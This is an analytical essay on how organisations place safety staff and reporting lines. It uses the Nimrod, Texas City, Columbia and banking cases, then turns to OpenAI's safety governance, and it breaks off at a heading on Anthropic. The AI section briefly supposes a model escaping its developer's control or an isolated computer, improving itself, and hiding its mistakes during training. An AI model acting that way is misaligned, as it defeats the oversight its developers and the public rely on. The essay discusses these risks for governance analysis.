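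Haddon-Cave also cited the Dutch traffic expert Hans Monderman, who believed that people feel less responsible the more rules they have. He said that removing confusing signs from some streets, following Monderman's approach, lowered accident rates because drivers and pedestrians took more care. The comparison is weak because a pedestrian who stops paying attention may get hit by a car, while a manager who stops paying attention to a tank usually works some distance away and is less likely to be hurt.

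But the contractors whose safety advisers could give orders had lower accident rates, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that giving safety staff any authority makes managers careless. In the 2019 ethnography, line managers' objectives still prevailed over safety professionals' advice, so those managers had hardly given up control. They might still have stopped thinking about the hazards. A manager who stops thinking about hazards but can still overrule the adviser is more dangerous than one who has given up that power too.

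A company could test this fairly cheaply by asking each supervisor to name the worst hazards on their shift and explain what controls them, once before the safety department takes over a task and again a year later. If the answers got worse only where the department had taken over, that would be decent evidence. For now, the case rests on anecdotes and a plausible mechanism. The harm may still be large, and the companies that suffer it most may be the least likely to notice, because their managers have stopped asking about the risk.

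### The Nimrod

A manager who has stopped taking responsibility for a risk is easy to identify, but when a dozen people and committees each hold part of the responsibility, it is harder to know whom to approach. Federal inspectors ran into this problem at Eastern University, and Britain's Ministry of Defence had it with an aircraft.

On 2 September 2006, a Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan within 90 seconds of mid-air refuelling. It exploded six minutes after the first fire warning, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had leaked and ignited on a hot pipe. The risk had existed since engineers designed and modified the aircraft from the 1960s onwards, and Nimrods had leaked fuel in the 1970s and 1980s without alarming anyone.

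*The Nimrod Review* (2009), the report of Haddon-Cave's two-year inquiry, examined how the ministry had missed the danger. The ministry had plenty of people working on safety, and in a later speech Haddon-Cave remarked on how many safety committees and working parties it had. He described an organisation so complicated that it was hard to tell who was responsible or accountable for what. Decisions and budgets had moved away from the people who knew the aircraft best to people in offices.

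The ministry had also commissioned a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. As quoted in London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance*, Haddon-Cave found that it took nearly four years, cost more than £400,000 and "missed the key dangers". The inquiry blamed the manufacturer for leaving a large share of the hazards unresolved, an independent adviser for supporting the work without reading the manufacturer's reports, and the ministry's own project team for then accepting it. All three had a part in checking the aircraft, and each could assume that the others were doing their share.

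The £400,000 was a visible cost, and somebody at the ministry must have approved it. The more serious harm was that people now had written assurance that the aircraft was safe. An engineer who worried about the hot pipe in 2005 would have had to find out which of the many committees could reopen the finished safety case, and then argue against it.

Responsibility does little to prevent an accident if it takes an inquiry to work out who held it. Haddon-Cave eventually identified people who had failed, but he started after the crash, and he had a team, two years and the authority of the Defence Secretary.

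*The Nimrod Review* puts much of the blame on cuts and constant reorganisation, which weakened the airworthiness system and distracted people from it, so an overgrown safety function is only part of the explanation. The ministry's logistics organisation was trying to cut its output costs by 20 per cent in five years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes the review's description of "deep organisational trauma" between 1998 and 2006. Many people also assumed that the aircraft must be safe because it had flown for 30 years, and a simpler set of committees might have assumed the same.

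It is also a single case, and Haddon-Cave studied it because it ended in disaster. Other organisations may have just as many safety committees without a crash, and they don't get two-year inquiries. The review is strong evidence that responsibility can get lost among many safety bodies and that this can matter, but it can't show how often this happens or how many committees are too many.

The ministry accepted nearly all of the review's 84 recommendations. In 2010 it set up a single regulator, the Military Aviation Authority (MAA). Named individuals at several levels, called "duty holders", became personally responsible for air safety. Anyone who delegated authority over airworthiness had to do so in a letter making clear that they remained responsible too. The MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* reports that, in 2012, duty holders had received and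 understood their letters and thought the rewritten rules were more concise and easier to find.

The reform also had hidden drawbacks. The first surge of new rules created what the MAA External Audit Panel calls a "bow wave" of work for the duty holders, who wanted a period of consolidation. The regulator had never reached its full staff, and the team running the incident-reporting system hadn't been able to make full use of the reports because it had other priority work. Those reports might have contained early signs of another fault like the Nimrod's. The ministry may have been right to accept these drawbacks, and the extra paperwork, in order to make clear whom to ask about a fault such as a leaking pipe.

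### Benefits that are equally hard to see

The safety budget also leaves out the benefits of expansion. In the invented company, 9,600 displaced hours and 9,200 hours of forms add up to 18,800 hours a year, or 47 for each of the 400 engineers. If the specialists' coordination saves each engineer that much time, about an hour a week, the company breaks even on time, without counting any effect on accidents.

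It is reasonable to hope for a saving of an hour a week. Before the specialists took over, an engineer who changed a pump might have had to work out which of six departments needed to know, then chase each one. When Eastern's health physicists offered to move the radioactive materials themselves, they spared the biology staff that part of the arrangements, but the saving would not have appeared in the safety office's accounts.

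The calculation treats all hours as equally valuable, but they probably aren't. If an hour of a specialist's work on hazards is worth two hours of an engineer's time, the total rises to the equivalent of 28,400 engineer hours (2 × 9,600 + 9,200), and each engineer would have to save 71 hours a year. A company that employs specialists because few people can do their work should probably use the higher figure.

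The average can also hide who gains and who loses. Suppose 100 engineers work on projects that involve many departments and save 188 hours each, while the other 300 work alone and save nothing. The total saving is still 18,800 hours, so the company breaks even, but each of the 300 spends 23 hours a year on a form that doesn't help them. They will complain, and the 100 who benefit may not realise that someone is saving them four hours a week. A researcher who asked this company's engineers about clutter would hear mostly from the 300. The company could exempt them from the form if the specialists don't need their answers.

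The safety work that Rae and Provan call a performance may help win a contract even if it protects nobody. The company then benefits from work that takes the supervisor's time away from the crew. That might be good business, but the company shouldn't record it as an investment in the crew's safety.

Avoided accidents are the most important benefit and the hardest to detect. At £50 an hour, 18,800 hours of coordination cost the company £940,000 a year. Suppose a serious accident at one of the plants it designs would cost £100 million. Even if the coordination saves no time, it pays for itself if it lowers the annual chance of such an accident by about one percentage point, say from 3 to 2 per cent.

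The company would struggle to tell whether it had achieved this. If the chance of an accident is 3 per cent a year, the company has about a 74 per cent chance of going ten years without one (0.97¹⁰). Lowering the annual chance to 2 per cent raises that to about 82 per cent (0.98¹⁰). A decade without an accident is therefore likely whether or not the coordination works, and a director who wants to cut the specialists can cite the same record as one who wants to hire more. They would learn more from a list of the dangerous mistakes the specialists caught in reviews, along with an engineer's opinion of how many the project teams would have caught on their own.

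## Whom should a safety function report to?

The managers in a safety unit's reporting line set its budget, pay and priorities, so a director who wants to cut the safety specialists will find it easier if they report to him. If a refinery's safety manager reports to the refinery manager, the same person decides whether to stop production for a repair and whether the safety manager gets a pay rise. If she reports to head office instead, she can object more freely, but she may hear about the repair too late for her objection to matter.

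### Cold water and an empty gun

After the space shuttle Columbia broke up in 2003, congressional staff had to judge NASA's plans for its safety office. They consulted several people, including David Woods, a safety researcher at Ohio State University who had advised the accident investigators. He sent them a paper on how organisations under pressure drift towards danger. They liked it and asked him how to design a safety office that would prevent the drift. In *How to design a safety organization*, Woods (2012) recalls that the question caught him off guard.

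Woods argues that the job is unstable because a safety office that does it properly raises questions that stop work, which he calls "cold water". Line managers then ask what they should do instead, given a deadline they can't move and a budget they can't raise. If the safety office has nothing to offer, it is holding "an empty gun". Managers learn that consulting it brings delay and no help, and they start to leave it out.

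Suppose an adviser at the solvents plant thinks a pump seal is worn and wants to shut the line down, while the production manager has an order to fill by Friday. If the adviser can pay for a fitter to change the seal overnight, the two will probably agree. If he can only repeat that the seal is worn, the manager may run the line anyway and invite the adviser to fewer meetings.

Safety offices are strongest just after an accident, when few managers want to argue with them. As the memory fades and production pressure returns, they lose influence. Woods believes this happened at NASA before the loss of Challenger in 1986 and again before the loss of Columbia. He also points out that spending on safety matters most when an organisation can least afford it. A plant with every crew on overtime, for example, needs another person to watch for hazards but has nobody to spare.

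### Four requirements that conflict

Woods told the congressional staff that a successful safety office meets four requirements:

- It is independent enough to challenge what senior managers believe about risk. Woods wants people outside the normal chain of command to choose its leaders and hold them to account, and he wants its money protected from headquarters.
- It is involved in everyday decisions. It might own the technical standards, grant waivers (permissions to depart from a standard) or review whether a system is ready to operate.
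- It is informed about how people actually do the work and what is about to change.
- It is informative, meaning that it can tell managers where the organisation is weak and which weakness to spend money on first.

Meeting all four at once is hard. An office that stays out of daily decisions keeps its independence but soon runs short of information. Managers who feel threatened by it can make this worse by keeping it busy with irrelevant statistics. Woods warns that a safety office can have a voice at the top of the organisation and still be cut off from operations. An office that takes part in everything hears a great deal but may come to see problems as the managers do.

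Coordination helps a safety adviser most by keeping her involved and informed. Woods wants safety offices to improve coordination across the chain of command, and he accepts that the overlap between units will look inefficient when money is short. An adviser at the solvents plant who keeps the list of shutdown jobs sits in the planning meetings and hears which crew is behind. She can also become more informative, because she may notice that the last three delays all began with late drawings from the same office. But she still needs time to work out why, and people who think of her as the scheduler may not ask for her views on anything else.

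A safety officer who also schedules work loses some independence. If she sets the order of the jobs and one crew ends up working above another, she has to report that her own schedule was dangerous. A plant's safety department has the same problem when it checks permits that its own adviser wrote. A new reporting line wouldn't solve this, because she would still be judging her own schedule even if she answered directly to the chief executive. She knows the schedule's weak points better than anyone, so her opinion is worth having, but somebody else should make the final check.

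Woods derived the four requirements from accidents and from research on how people make decisions. He didn't compare organisations that meet them with organisations that don't. The requirements are useful for identifying what would be lost under a proposed arrangement, but they aren't enough to decide whom a safety function should report to.

### Texas City and a line to the chief executive

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's refinery in Texas City overfilled a tower while restarting a unit. Flammable liquid spilled from a stack and ignited, and the explosion killed 15 people and injured about 180. The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, a consultant to the US Chemical Safety Board's investigation, thought BP's organisational structure was partly to blame.

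BP was decentralised, and Hopkins argues that an engineer's warning had to pass up through managers who answered for costs and output. Each could play it down without lying, by adding that the equipment had run for years or that the repair could wait for the next budget. He proposed that technical experts and safety specialists answer to their own central function, with a quick route to the chief executive. Hopkins (2019) makes the general case in *Organising for Safety*, with examples from oil, mining and the Australian Air Force. He argues that campaigns to change a company's culture seldom work because culture comes from the company's structure. In an interview with Safety Solutions, a trade magazine, he said a company needs a chief risk officer who reports to the chief executive and has the power to impose rules.

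The more managers a warning must pass through, the less likely it is to reach the chief executive intact. If there are four, and each passes it on undiluted 80 per cent of the time, it arrives intact about 41 per cent of the time (0.8⁴). With only a safety director in between, the figure is 80 per cent. But someone has to sort the warnings. If a company has 50 plants and each produces three warnings a week, the chief executive can't read all 150. Hopkins's arrangement gives the sorting to someone with no production target.

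But the chief executive has commercial priorities too. BP's leaders had ordered deep cost cuts at the refineries before the explosion, so a direct line would have carried the warnings to the people who wanted the savings. Hopkins could reply that they would at least have known what they were risking. That is reasonable, but it means his proposal would only inform the chief executive, who could still choose to take the risk.

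His cases are also mostly disasters. To show that decentralisation caused them, he would need to know how many equally decentralised companies had no explosion.

*The Organisational Salience and the Perceived Influence of Operational Safety Professionals*, Balu's thesis at Hopkins's own university, examines how far Hopkins's hypothesis matches the experience of people in the industry. Balu interviewed 30 professionals from nine companies in the Australian resources sector and wrote a case study of each company. The technical safety specialists typically couldn't fulfil their responsibilities within the roles their companies had given them, and they challenged the limits of those roles or found a way round them. For example, a specialist might ring a former colleague at head office when the site manager won't listen.

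Balu concluded that structure affects how much influence specialists have, but that support from leaders, the management systems and the specialist's personal credibility can strengthen or weaken it. The companies widely expected specialists to be persuasive, which Balu takes as a sign that the companies accepted that specialists would have little formal authority.

The thesis supports a weaker version of Hopkins's claim. It measured influence as the specialists perceived it, not accidents, and people who feel ignored may overrate how much a better place on the organisation chart would help them. Leadership and structure are also hard to separate, because a chief executive who cares about safety can create a central reporting line and a less interested successor can abolish it. Still, unlike personal credibility, a formal line remains in place when the specialist leaves.

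### NASA after Columbia

NASA had an unusually public chance to redesign its reporting lines after the loss of the space shuttle Columbia. During launch, a piece of insulating foam broke off the fuel tank and damaged the left wing. Engineers worried about the strike while the shuttle was in orbit, but managers decided it was not a danger. The shuttle broke up on its return on 1 February 2003, and all seven astronauts died.

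The Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that safety staff had attended the meetings about the foam but hadn't raised independent challenges. The shuttle programme also paid for much of the safety work meant to oversee it. The board admired the US Navy's submarine programmes, where the engineers who control the technical requirements are separate from the managers who are responsible for cost and schedule.

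The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended that NASA create an independent technical authority along similar lines. The authority would own the shuttle's technical requirements and have the sole power to waive them. It would also decide what counted as an anomaly and check independently that the shuttle was ready to launch. Headquarters would fund it directly, and it would have no responsibility for schedule or programme cost. The board separately recommended that the headquarters safety office have direct authority over the shuttle programme's safety staff.

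The board wanted headquarters to fund the authority so that it would be independent of the shuttle programme. Woods welcomed the board's proposals, but he wanted the safety office's funding to be independent of headquarters as well, because he expected senior managers to try to dominate the office sooner or later. The board's design also doesn't solve the problem of self-review, because an engineer who has approved a waiver has a reason to go on believing that it was safe.

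At first NASA followed the recommendation fairly closely. It made its chief engineer the technical authority, and he gave named engineers "warrants" to decide technical questions in their fields. Michael Griffin, who became administrator in 2005, changed this. Under NASA's 2007 rules, technical authority ran through the directors of its field centres, such as the Johnson Space Center in Houston. It remained separate from the programmes and was funded separately. An engineer who disagreed with a programme manager could take the dispute up her own reporting line as far as the administrator.

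This put the authority closer to the engineers who knew the hardware, but probably made it less independent than the board had intended. A centre's director wants large programmes to bring work to his centre, so he has reason to keep their managers happy.

A test came in June 2006, when NASA met to decide whether the shuttle Discovery was ready to fly. Engineers hadn't yet redesigned some foam on the fuel tank that might break off, and the chief engineer and the head of safety both declared the shuttle not ready. Griffin heard them out but decided to launch, reasoning that the crew could shelter on the space station if foam damaged the shuttle. The two officials didn't appeal. Discovery flew in July and returned safely.

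The safe return doesn't prove that Griffin was right, since a one-in-50 risk ends well 49 times out of 50. But the meeting does show what direct access to the head of an organisation can achieve. During Columbia's last flight, the worried engineers never got a proper hearing from the people in charge. Three years later, two senior officials told the administrator plainly that they objected. They couldn't veto the decision, but everyone knew who was responsible for going ahead.

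### Evidence from banks

Large companies have too few disasters for anyone to compare accident rates under different reporting lines with much confidence. Banks offer better data, because their shares trade every day and they publish how their risk managers fit into the organisation. Their risk managers also have roughly the same problem as safety staff, because they have to be able to tell traders who earn bonuses for taking risks to stop.

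*Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (Ellul and Yerramilli, 2010) studied the 74 largest publicly listed American bank holding companies, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. It used annual reports and shareholder documents to score the strength of each company's risk management. Part of the score reflected the status of the chief risk officer: whether the bank had one, whether the officer was among the five best-paid executives, and how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's. The rest reflected the board's risk committee, including how often it met and whether its members had worked in banking.

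Banks that scored well in 2006 held fewer of the mortgage securities that caused the financial crisis, and fewer of their loans went bad in 2007 and 2008. Ellul and Yerramilli then compared each bank with itself across the years 2000 to 2008, which rules out explanations based on permanent differences between banks. They measured tail risk, roughly how badly a bank's shares did on the stock market's worst days. When a bank's score rose by one standard deviation (a measure of spread), its tail risk the following year was lower by 0.62 standard deviations, which is a large effect.

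Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) extended the period to 1995–2010 in a later version of the paper with the same title. Banks with higher scores again had lower tail risk the following year, and they were also more profitable. So strong risk managers don't seem to have reduced these banks' profits.

The main worry is that a cautious bank may both promote its risk officer and take fewer risks, without the first causing the second. Comparing a bank with its own earlier years doesn't solve this if a cautious new chief executive does both. Ellul and Yerramilli tried to isolate the effect of the score by using each bank's history from three or more years earlier. The method works only if that history affects the bank's current risk through the score alone, and it is hard to be sure of that.

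The score also mostly measures status and captures little about the reporting line. In an appendix, Ellul and Yerramilli (2012) tried an alternative score that included whether the risk function reported to the board. But this was one of seven components, so the score can't isolate the reporting line's effect.

Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012) found that during the financial crisis, shares fell less at banks whose chief risk officer reported to the board than at banks where the officer reported to the chief executive. This counts against Hopkins's view that the reporting line should end at the chief executive, and fits the objection that a chief executive has commercial priorities too. But banks chose their own reporting lines, so the more careful ones may have chosen the board.

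American law has since required the chief risk officer at larger banks to report directly to both the chief executive and the board's risk committee. *Causal Impact of Risk Oversight Function on Bank Risk*, a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, raises the possibility that banks comply while treating the requirement as a nuisance. A bank can comply by setting up both reporting lines and still give the officer too little money and information to use them effectively.

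The comparison with industry also has limits. A bank's risk officer can see most positions on a screen at head office, while a refinery's specialists may have to inspect a valve in person to know its condition. A refinery therefore probably loses more information than a bank does when its safety staff report centrally.

### A French company moves its specialists out

In *OHS specialists*, Bisbau (2025) describes a French energy company that went in the opposite direction from the one Hopkins recommends. It had several thousand employees and dozens of industrial sites, some with only a small team. Its health and safety specialists used to belong to a single autonomous department close to top management. The company's leaders thought the specialists had lost touch with the work and were writing instructions that didn't always suit the sites. The leaders moved ten of the specialists into the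 two divisions that dealt with the sites. The rest stayed at head office, but under the human resources department.

Bisbau interviewed 22 people, including specialists, operations managers and team leaders, and spent 91 hours observing the work. Specialists who had moved admitted that they had sometimes been out of touch before the move without realising it. They now met operators and site managers more often and understood some things better, as the company had wanted.

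The specialists also lost some contact with one another. They used to work on each subject in twos and threes, but now many worked alone or travelled constantly. One said that people in all three divisions sometimes worked on the same subject without knowing it. The specialist said this was fine if they reached the same answer, but left unfinished a sentence about what happened if they didn't. New recruits didn't know their counterparts in the other divisions. Another specialist thought the three groups needed somewhere to meet and agree on things, but didn't feel able to get anyone to listen.

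At one safety event, an operator asked a question and got opposite answers from a specialist and a "safety relay", a manager with the extra duty of passing safety information to the teams. When both searched their laptops for proof, the specialist found the official procedure, and the relay found an internal poster that the specialists hadn't produced and that turned out to be wrong. Before the reorganisation, only the specialists could issue safety documents, so the relay would have had no such poster.

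The specialists had also lost some of their power to stop work. One recalled that he used to ring up about a problem and "the work would stop". Now he supposed he would have to convince his manager, who would have to convince the next manager up. Hopkins worried about this chain. But the specialist was describing what he expected, and may not have tried it yet.

Bisbau calls the study exploratory, and it came only nine months into a longer project. It covers workers' health and safety but not industrial safety, which includes the risk of a major explosion. The company also moved its specialists closer to the sites and lowered their standing at the same time. If it had moved them but kept their direct line to senior management, they might have gained the knowledge without losing the power to stop work. Regular meetings between the three groups might have prevented much of the duplication.

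Some statistical evidence favours spreading responsibility for safety. Lauver and Trank (2012), in *Safety and Organizational Design Factors*, surveyed managers at American organisations and compared their answers with five years of injury records, weighted by how serious the injuries were. Among the 48 organisations with complete data, those with more decentralised responsibility for safety tended to have fewer injuries. The correlation was −0.37, so differences in decentralisation were associated with about 14 per cent of the variation in injuries.

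This is weak evidence about reporting lines. The managers rated statements, including that each department was responsible for its own safety procedures and that people saw safety as everyone's concern. An organisation could score highly on both and still have its safety specialists report to head office. The organisations volunteered in response to advertisements, and only senior managers answered the survey, so their answers may describe official policy better than daily practice.

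Injury records are also a poor guide to the risk of major accidents. Sprains and strains were the most common injuries in the sample, and a company can reduce those while a tower full of flammable liquid becomes more dangerous. BP's managers had been reassured by Texas City's low injury rate before the explosion.

Lauver and Trank point to a disaster that complicates Hopkins's argument. Before the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, BP had moved from teams responsible for individual wells to a structure organised by specialism. According to the official inquiry, the change left people confused about who was responsible for what. Giving specialists their own reporting line can therefore create a new danger if nobody settles how they and the managers who run the work divide responsibility.

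### Central, embedded and mixed arrangements

None of these studies compared major accidents under different reporting lines, so the table lists likely effects inferred from the studies' observations and arguments.

| Arrangement | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| Central: specialists answer to a head of safety at head office | They can object without risking their pay. They share expertise and give consistent advice. Warnings bypass managers with production targets. | They hear about problems late. Their rules may not suit the sites. Managers may treat them as outsiders. |
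| Embedded: specialists answer to the manager of a site or division | They know the work and the people. They can help before a decision is final. | The manager they may need to oppose sets their pay. They can become isolated, duplicate work and contradict one another. |
| Mixed: specialists work at a site but answer to head office for pay and professional judgement | They know the site and have some protection when they object. | They have two bosses, who may disagree about priorities. It can be unclear who decides. |

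BP chose a mixed arrangement after the oil spill. It created a central safety and operational risk function that reported to the chief executive. The function's specialists worked in the operating units and had the power to intervene.

Woods offers a theoretical reason to prefer overlapping reporting lines. He compares safety margins to a fishery, where each boat gains by catching more but together the boats can destroy the stock. The political economist Elinor Ostrom found that people can manage shared resources well through several overlapping authorities, none of which is fully in charge, and that orders from a central authority often work badly. Woods suggests that a safety office should be one of these overlapping authorities, linking managers close to the work with those who have a wider view.

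The analogy is imperfect because fishermen can see their catches shrink and expect to fish the same water next year. A plant manager may not notice that a safety margin has shrunk, and may have changed jobs before the consequences appear. Overlapping authority can also turn into the tangle of committees that Haddon-Cave found behind the Nimrod crash, unless it is clear who makes the final decision.

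A company can decide separately who directs a specialist's work, who sets her pay and who hears her objections. At the solvents plant, the plant manager could direct the advisers' daily work while a head of safety at headquarters appraised them and took unresolved disputes to the chief executive. An adviser could then refuse to approve a job without worrying that the plant manager would cut his bonus.

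A safety manager with two bosses might also end up with more work. A plant manager who controls his week can easily hand him permits and schedules, because he is on site and knows everyone. Head office is more likely to want reports and audit evidence. If the plant fills 40 hours of his week and head office asks for another ten, he has to drop something, probably whatever neither boss checks, which could well be the site walks.

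## How do frontier AI developers arrange safety teams and reporting lines?

Frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, also have to decide whom their safety staff report to. Their models pose less familiar hazards than an overfilled refinery tower. A model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a power company's computers, or it could escape its developer's control. But the choice is the same as at the refinery, between safety staff who hear about problems early and safety staff who can object freely.

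Most public information about developers' safety teams and reporting lines comes from their frontier safety frameworks, which are their published rules for testing models for severe risks and deciding on safeguards. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies with a framework. The frameworks explain how a company intends to make decisions, but much less is public about how it made any particular one.

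### How OpenAI decides on a model

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025) covers three kinds of dangerous capability: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves AI. Each has two thresholds. A model at the High threshold significantly increases an existing risk, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical threshold could create an unprecedented threat, so OpenAI also needs safeguards during development.

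When a new OpenAI model may have reached the High threshold for cyberattacks, staff first run automated tests. They may follow these with slower "deep dive" tests that can involve outside experts. They put the results in a Capabilities Report and describe the planned protections in a Safeguards Report. Both go to the Safety Advisory Group, which OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* describes as a team of safety leaders from across the company. The group can recommend release, ask for more tests, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose others. The chief executive, or someone he designates, then makes the decision and accepts any remaining risk.

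The Safety Advisory Group has no authority to decide on a release. Leadership can reject its advice or decide without consulting it, because under the framework the group can't "filibuster". Leadership also appoints the group's members for one-year terms and chooses its chair, who has the final say within the group. This is nearly the opposite of what Woods wanted, which was for people outside the chain of command to choose a safety office's leaders. A member who repeatedly advises against releases can serve another term only if reappointed by the leaders who wanted those releases.

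A reasonable argument for leaving the decision with the chief executive is that it makes clear who is responsible. When NASA's administrator overruled his chief engineer and head of safety in 2006, everyone knew who had taken the risk. OpenAI's process could make responsibility equally clear, at least inside the company, because staff record the group's advice and reasoning, and employees can ask for a summary. OpenAI promises to publish its reasons for major releases, but it doesn't promise to disclose when leadership has rejected the group's advice.

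The board can reverse the chief executive's decisions or order a different course, and its Safety and Security Committee can review decisions and demand reports. The framework gives the committee "visibility into processes" but doesn't guarantee that it sees every report before a release, so the committee may need some idea of what to ask for.

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has become more independent since the company created it in May 2024. According to the newsletter Obsolete, its original members included the chief executive, Sam Altman, and five senior staff, among them the heads of safety and preparedness. They would have been reviewing their own work. Altman had left the committee by that September, when OpenAI named Zico Kolter, a professor at Carnegie Mellon University, as chair. The committee now belongs to the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that controls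 the business. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, the attorneys general of California and Delaware secured terms that let the committee halt a release even if the model meets the company's own risk thresholds. This power is stronger than any the Safety Advisory Group has.

A spokesperson told Obsolete in April 2025 that Sandhini Agarwal had led OpenAI's advisory group for two months and was in effect running all of the company's safety governance. Agarwal may no longer be chair, because terms last a year and OpenAI expects the position to rotate.

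OpenAI later added reviews at earlier stages of development. *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes three stages. Researchers first train and test a model in an isolated environment, then employees use it for practical work, and finally outsiders get access. A model needs a safety review before each move to the next stage. OpenAI says it "may" take its conclusions to the Safety Advisory Group, whereas under the 2025 framework the group reviews every release the framework covers. Some discretion is sensible, because a committee that examined every experimental model would soon have a long queue. But the post doesn't specify which reviews can go ahead without the group, or who would then decide.

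### From Superalignment to a vice president of research and safety

OpenAI has rearranged its safety staff several times. In 2023 it announced a Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves, and pledged 20 per cent of its computing power to the team. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024 and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Miles Brundage resigned that October. He had led a team on readiness for artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people at most intellectual work), and OpenAI split the team among other departments.

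OpenAI's Mission Alignment team lasted 16 months, until February 2026. OpenAI had described the team's job as helping employees and the public understand the company's mission. TNW's *OpenAI has folded safety into research again* calls the team Superalignment's successor, but that job was quite different from technical research on controlling AI. The team's leader, Joshua Achiam, became "chief futurist" and had left OpenAI by August.

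The closures therefore did not each remove another group of safety specialists doing the same work. They do suggest that these teams depended heavily on their leaders, since two of the teams closed as soon as their leaders left.

The July 2026 change affected OpenAI's main safety organisation. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, was leaving. Mark Chen, the chief research officer, told staff that the safety teams would report to Mia Glaese, who would take a new post as vice president of research and safety. TNW reports that OpenAI kept Heidecke's post and that Saachi Jain filled it temporarily while the company looked for a permanent successor. By late September OpenAI was calling Jain its head of safety systems, without the word "interim". Engadget's *OpenAI's head of safety is reportedly leaving as part of company reorganization* instead presents Glaese's post as a replacement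 for Heidecke's.

Chen's reason was that safety work should be part of developing a model, with an "earlier and more direct role" in decisions about models, products and launches. He has a point, because if a safety researcher discovers during training that a model has learned to hide its mistakes, the training team can still change the training, whereas a week before launch the company has to delay the launch or release a model it knows is flawed. The French energy company moved its safety specialists closer to its sites for a similar reason, and the specialists did learn more about the work.

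Critics reply that a safety team inside research has less independence and less power to delay or block a product. For example, a safety researcher who asks for another month of tests may be asking their own boss to miss a target.

Chen's argument is strongest for finding and fixing problems during training, while the critics' is strongest for the final judgement on whether a model is safe enough. OpenAI could have integrated the work done during training and kept the final judgement separate. In principle the Safety Advisory Group provides that separation, since it sends its advice straight to leadership. But its members are internal safety leaders, and any who work in the teams under Glaese now answer to an executive who is also responsible for research. The reorganisation may have made the group less independent without changing its rules.

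The effect of the change also depends on the arrangement it replaced. Heidecke's teams were hardly independent of the company's commercial aims before July, and TNW notes that OpenAI had already put safety under a research leader once in the previous two years. Critics would have a stronger case if they could point to a model that safety staff delayed under the old arrangement but could not have delayed under the new one. Nobody outside the company has the records to identify one.

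### The dispute over the Preparedness team

OpenAI set up its Preparedness team in late 2023 to assess whether its models could cause catastrophes and to design safeguards. In August 2026 the Financial Times reported that the company had disbanded the team at the end of July. Other coverage included Dent's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (2026) and TNW's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026). According to the report, senior staff in existing teams had taken over the work, with different people responsible for biological risks and for cyberattacks. The team's head, Dylan Scandinaro, who had joined from Anthropic in February, moved to work on AI systems that improve themselves.

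An OpenAI spokesperson denied the Financial Times report, telling TNW on 18 August, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team." The spokesperson said the company had research leaders for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for AI self-improvement, who all reported to Jain. The Financial Times has not withdrawn its report.

In both accounts, different senior people are responsible for different risks, but the accounts differ on whether those people still form a team. The newspaper reported that they are scattered among other teams, while according to OpenAI they share a boss, Jain, who can compare their findings. However, Jain also has to run the rest of the safety organisation, and OpenAI's denial didn't name a new head of Preparedness.

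This matters most when two risks combine. Suppose the cybersecurity specialists find that a model can sometimes escape from an isolated computer, and the self-improvement specialists find that it can run its own experiments for days. Each result might fall below the relevant threshold, but together they mean that the model could escape and continue to improve. To notice this, somebody has to see both results and have time to think about them. A single team would probably notice sooner than specialists in different departments, unless the specialists' shared boss deliberately looks for such combinations.

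There is also a case for splitting safety work among teams. TNW points out that a central risk team can turn into a place where people file warnings and forget them. A biologist who sits with the engineers building a model's biological safeguards can tell them about a broken filter the day she finds it.

OpenAI had already tried something similar. When an earlier head of Preparedness, Joaquin Quiñonero Candela, left the job in spring 2025, a spokesperson told Obsolete that several teams now shared the work. By December the company wanted a single leader again, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI hiring senior preparedness lead as AI safety scrutiny grows* (2025) describes a job leading the technical strategy and execution of the whole framework. Scandinaro held that job for about five months. OpenAI hasn't explained why it needed one person for the work in December but could spread it among three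 in July. Both choices are defensible, but such frequent changes make it hard for staff to know whom to approach with a concern.

### OpenAI's rules in practice

In the April 2025 framework, OpenAI said it expected to update the rules again before any of its models reached the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* reported on 18 August 2026 that a rewrite was under way. Two weeks later, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that a model called Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks, and linked to the April 2025 version for the rules. OpenAI therefore had to apply rules it had expected to update by then. The process still produced a commercially inconvenient public finding, which counts in its favour.

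Later that month OpenAI decided not to release a successor, GPT-6.1 Astra. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* quotes Jain's explanation that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within what users had authorised. OpenAI could evidently hold back a model two months after the July reorganisation, but we can't tell from the decision who made it or whether the Safety Advisory Group asked for it. The stated reason also falls outside the framework's three kinds of dangerous capability, so OpenAI may have used a different process. The critics' prediction is about cases where the research leaders want to go ahead and the safety staff don't, and this may not have been one.

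OpenAI has also used its discretion over which products need a published safety report. In April 2025 it released GPT-4.1 without a system card (a report on a model's capabilities, tests and safeguards), saying that GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Obsolete contrasts this with Deep Research, a web-searching tool. OpenAI did call that tool a frontier model in a report, but published the report weeks after releasing the tool. A developer can follow a careful process fully and still avoid scrutiny by deciding that the process doesn't apply to a particular model.

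An anonymous former employee told Obsolete that even insiders struggled to find out what the company had promised on safety, whether it had kept the promise and who was working on it. This is one person's recollection from before the current framework, but it still matters because a published diagram of responsibilities does little good if staff can't use it.

### Anthropic's officer and trust

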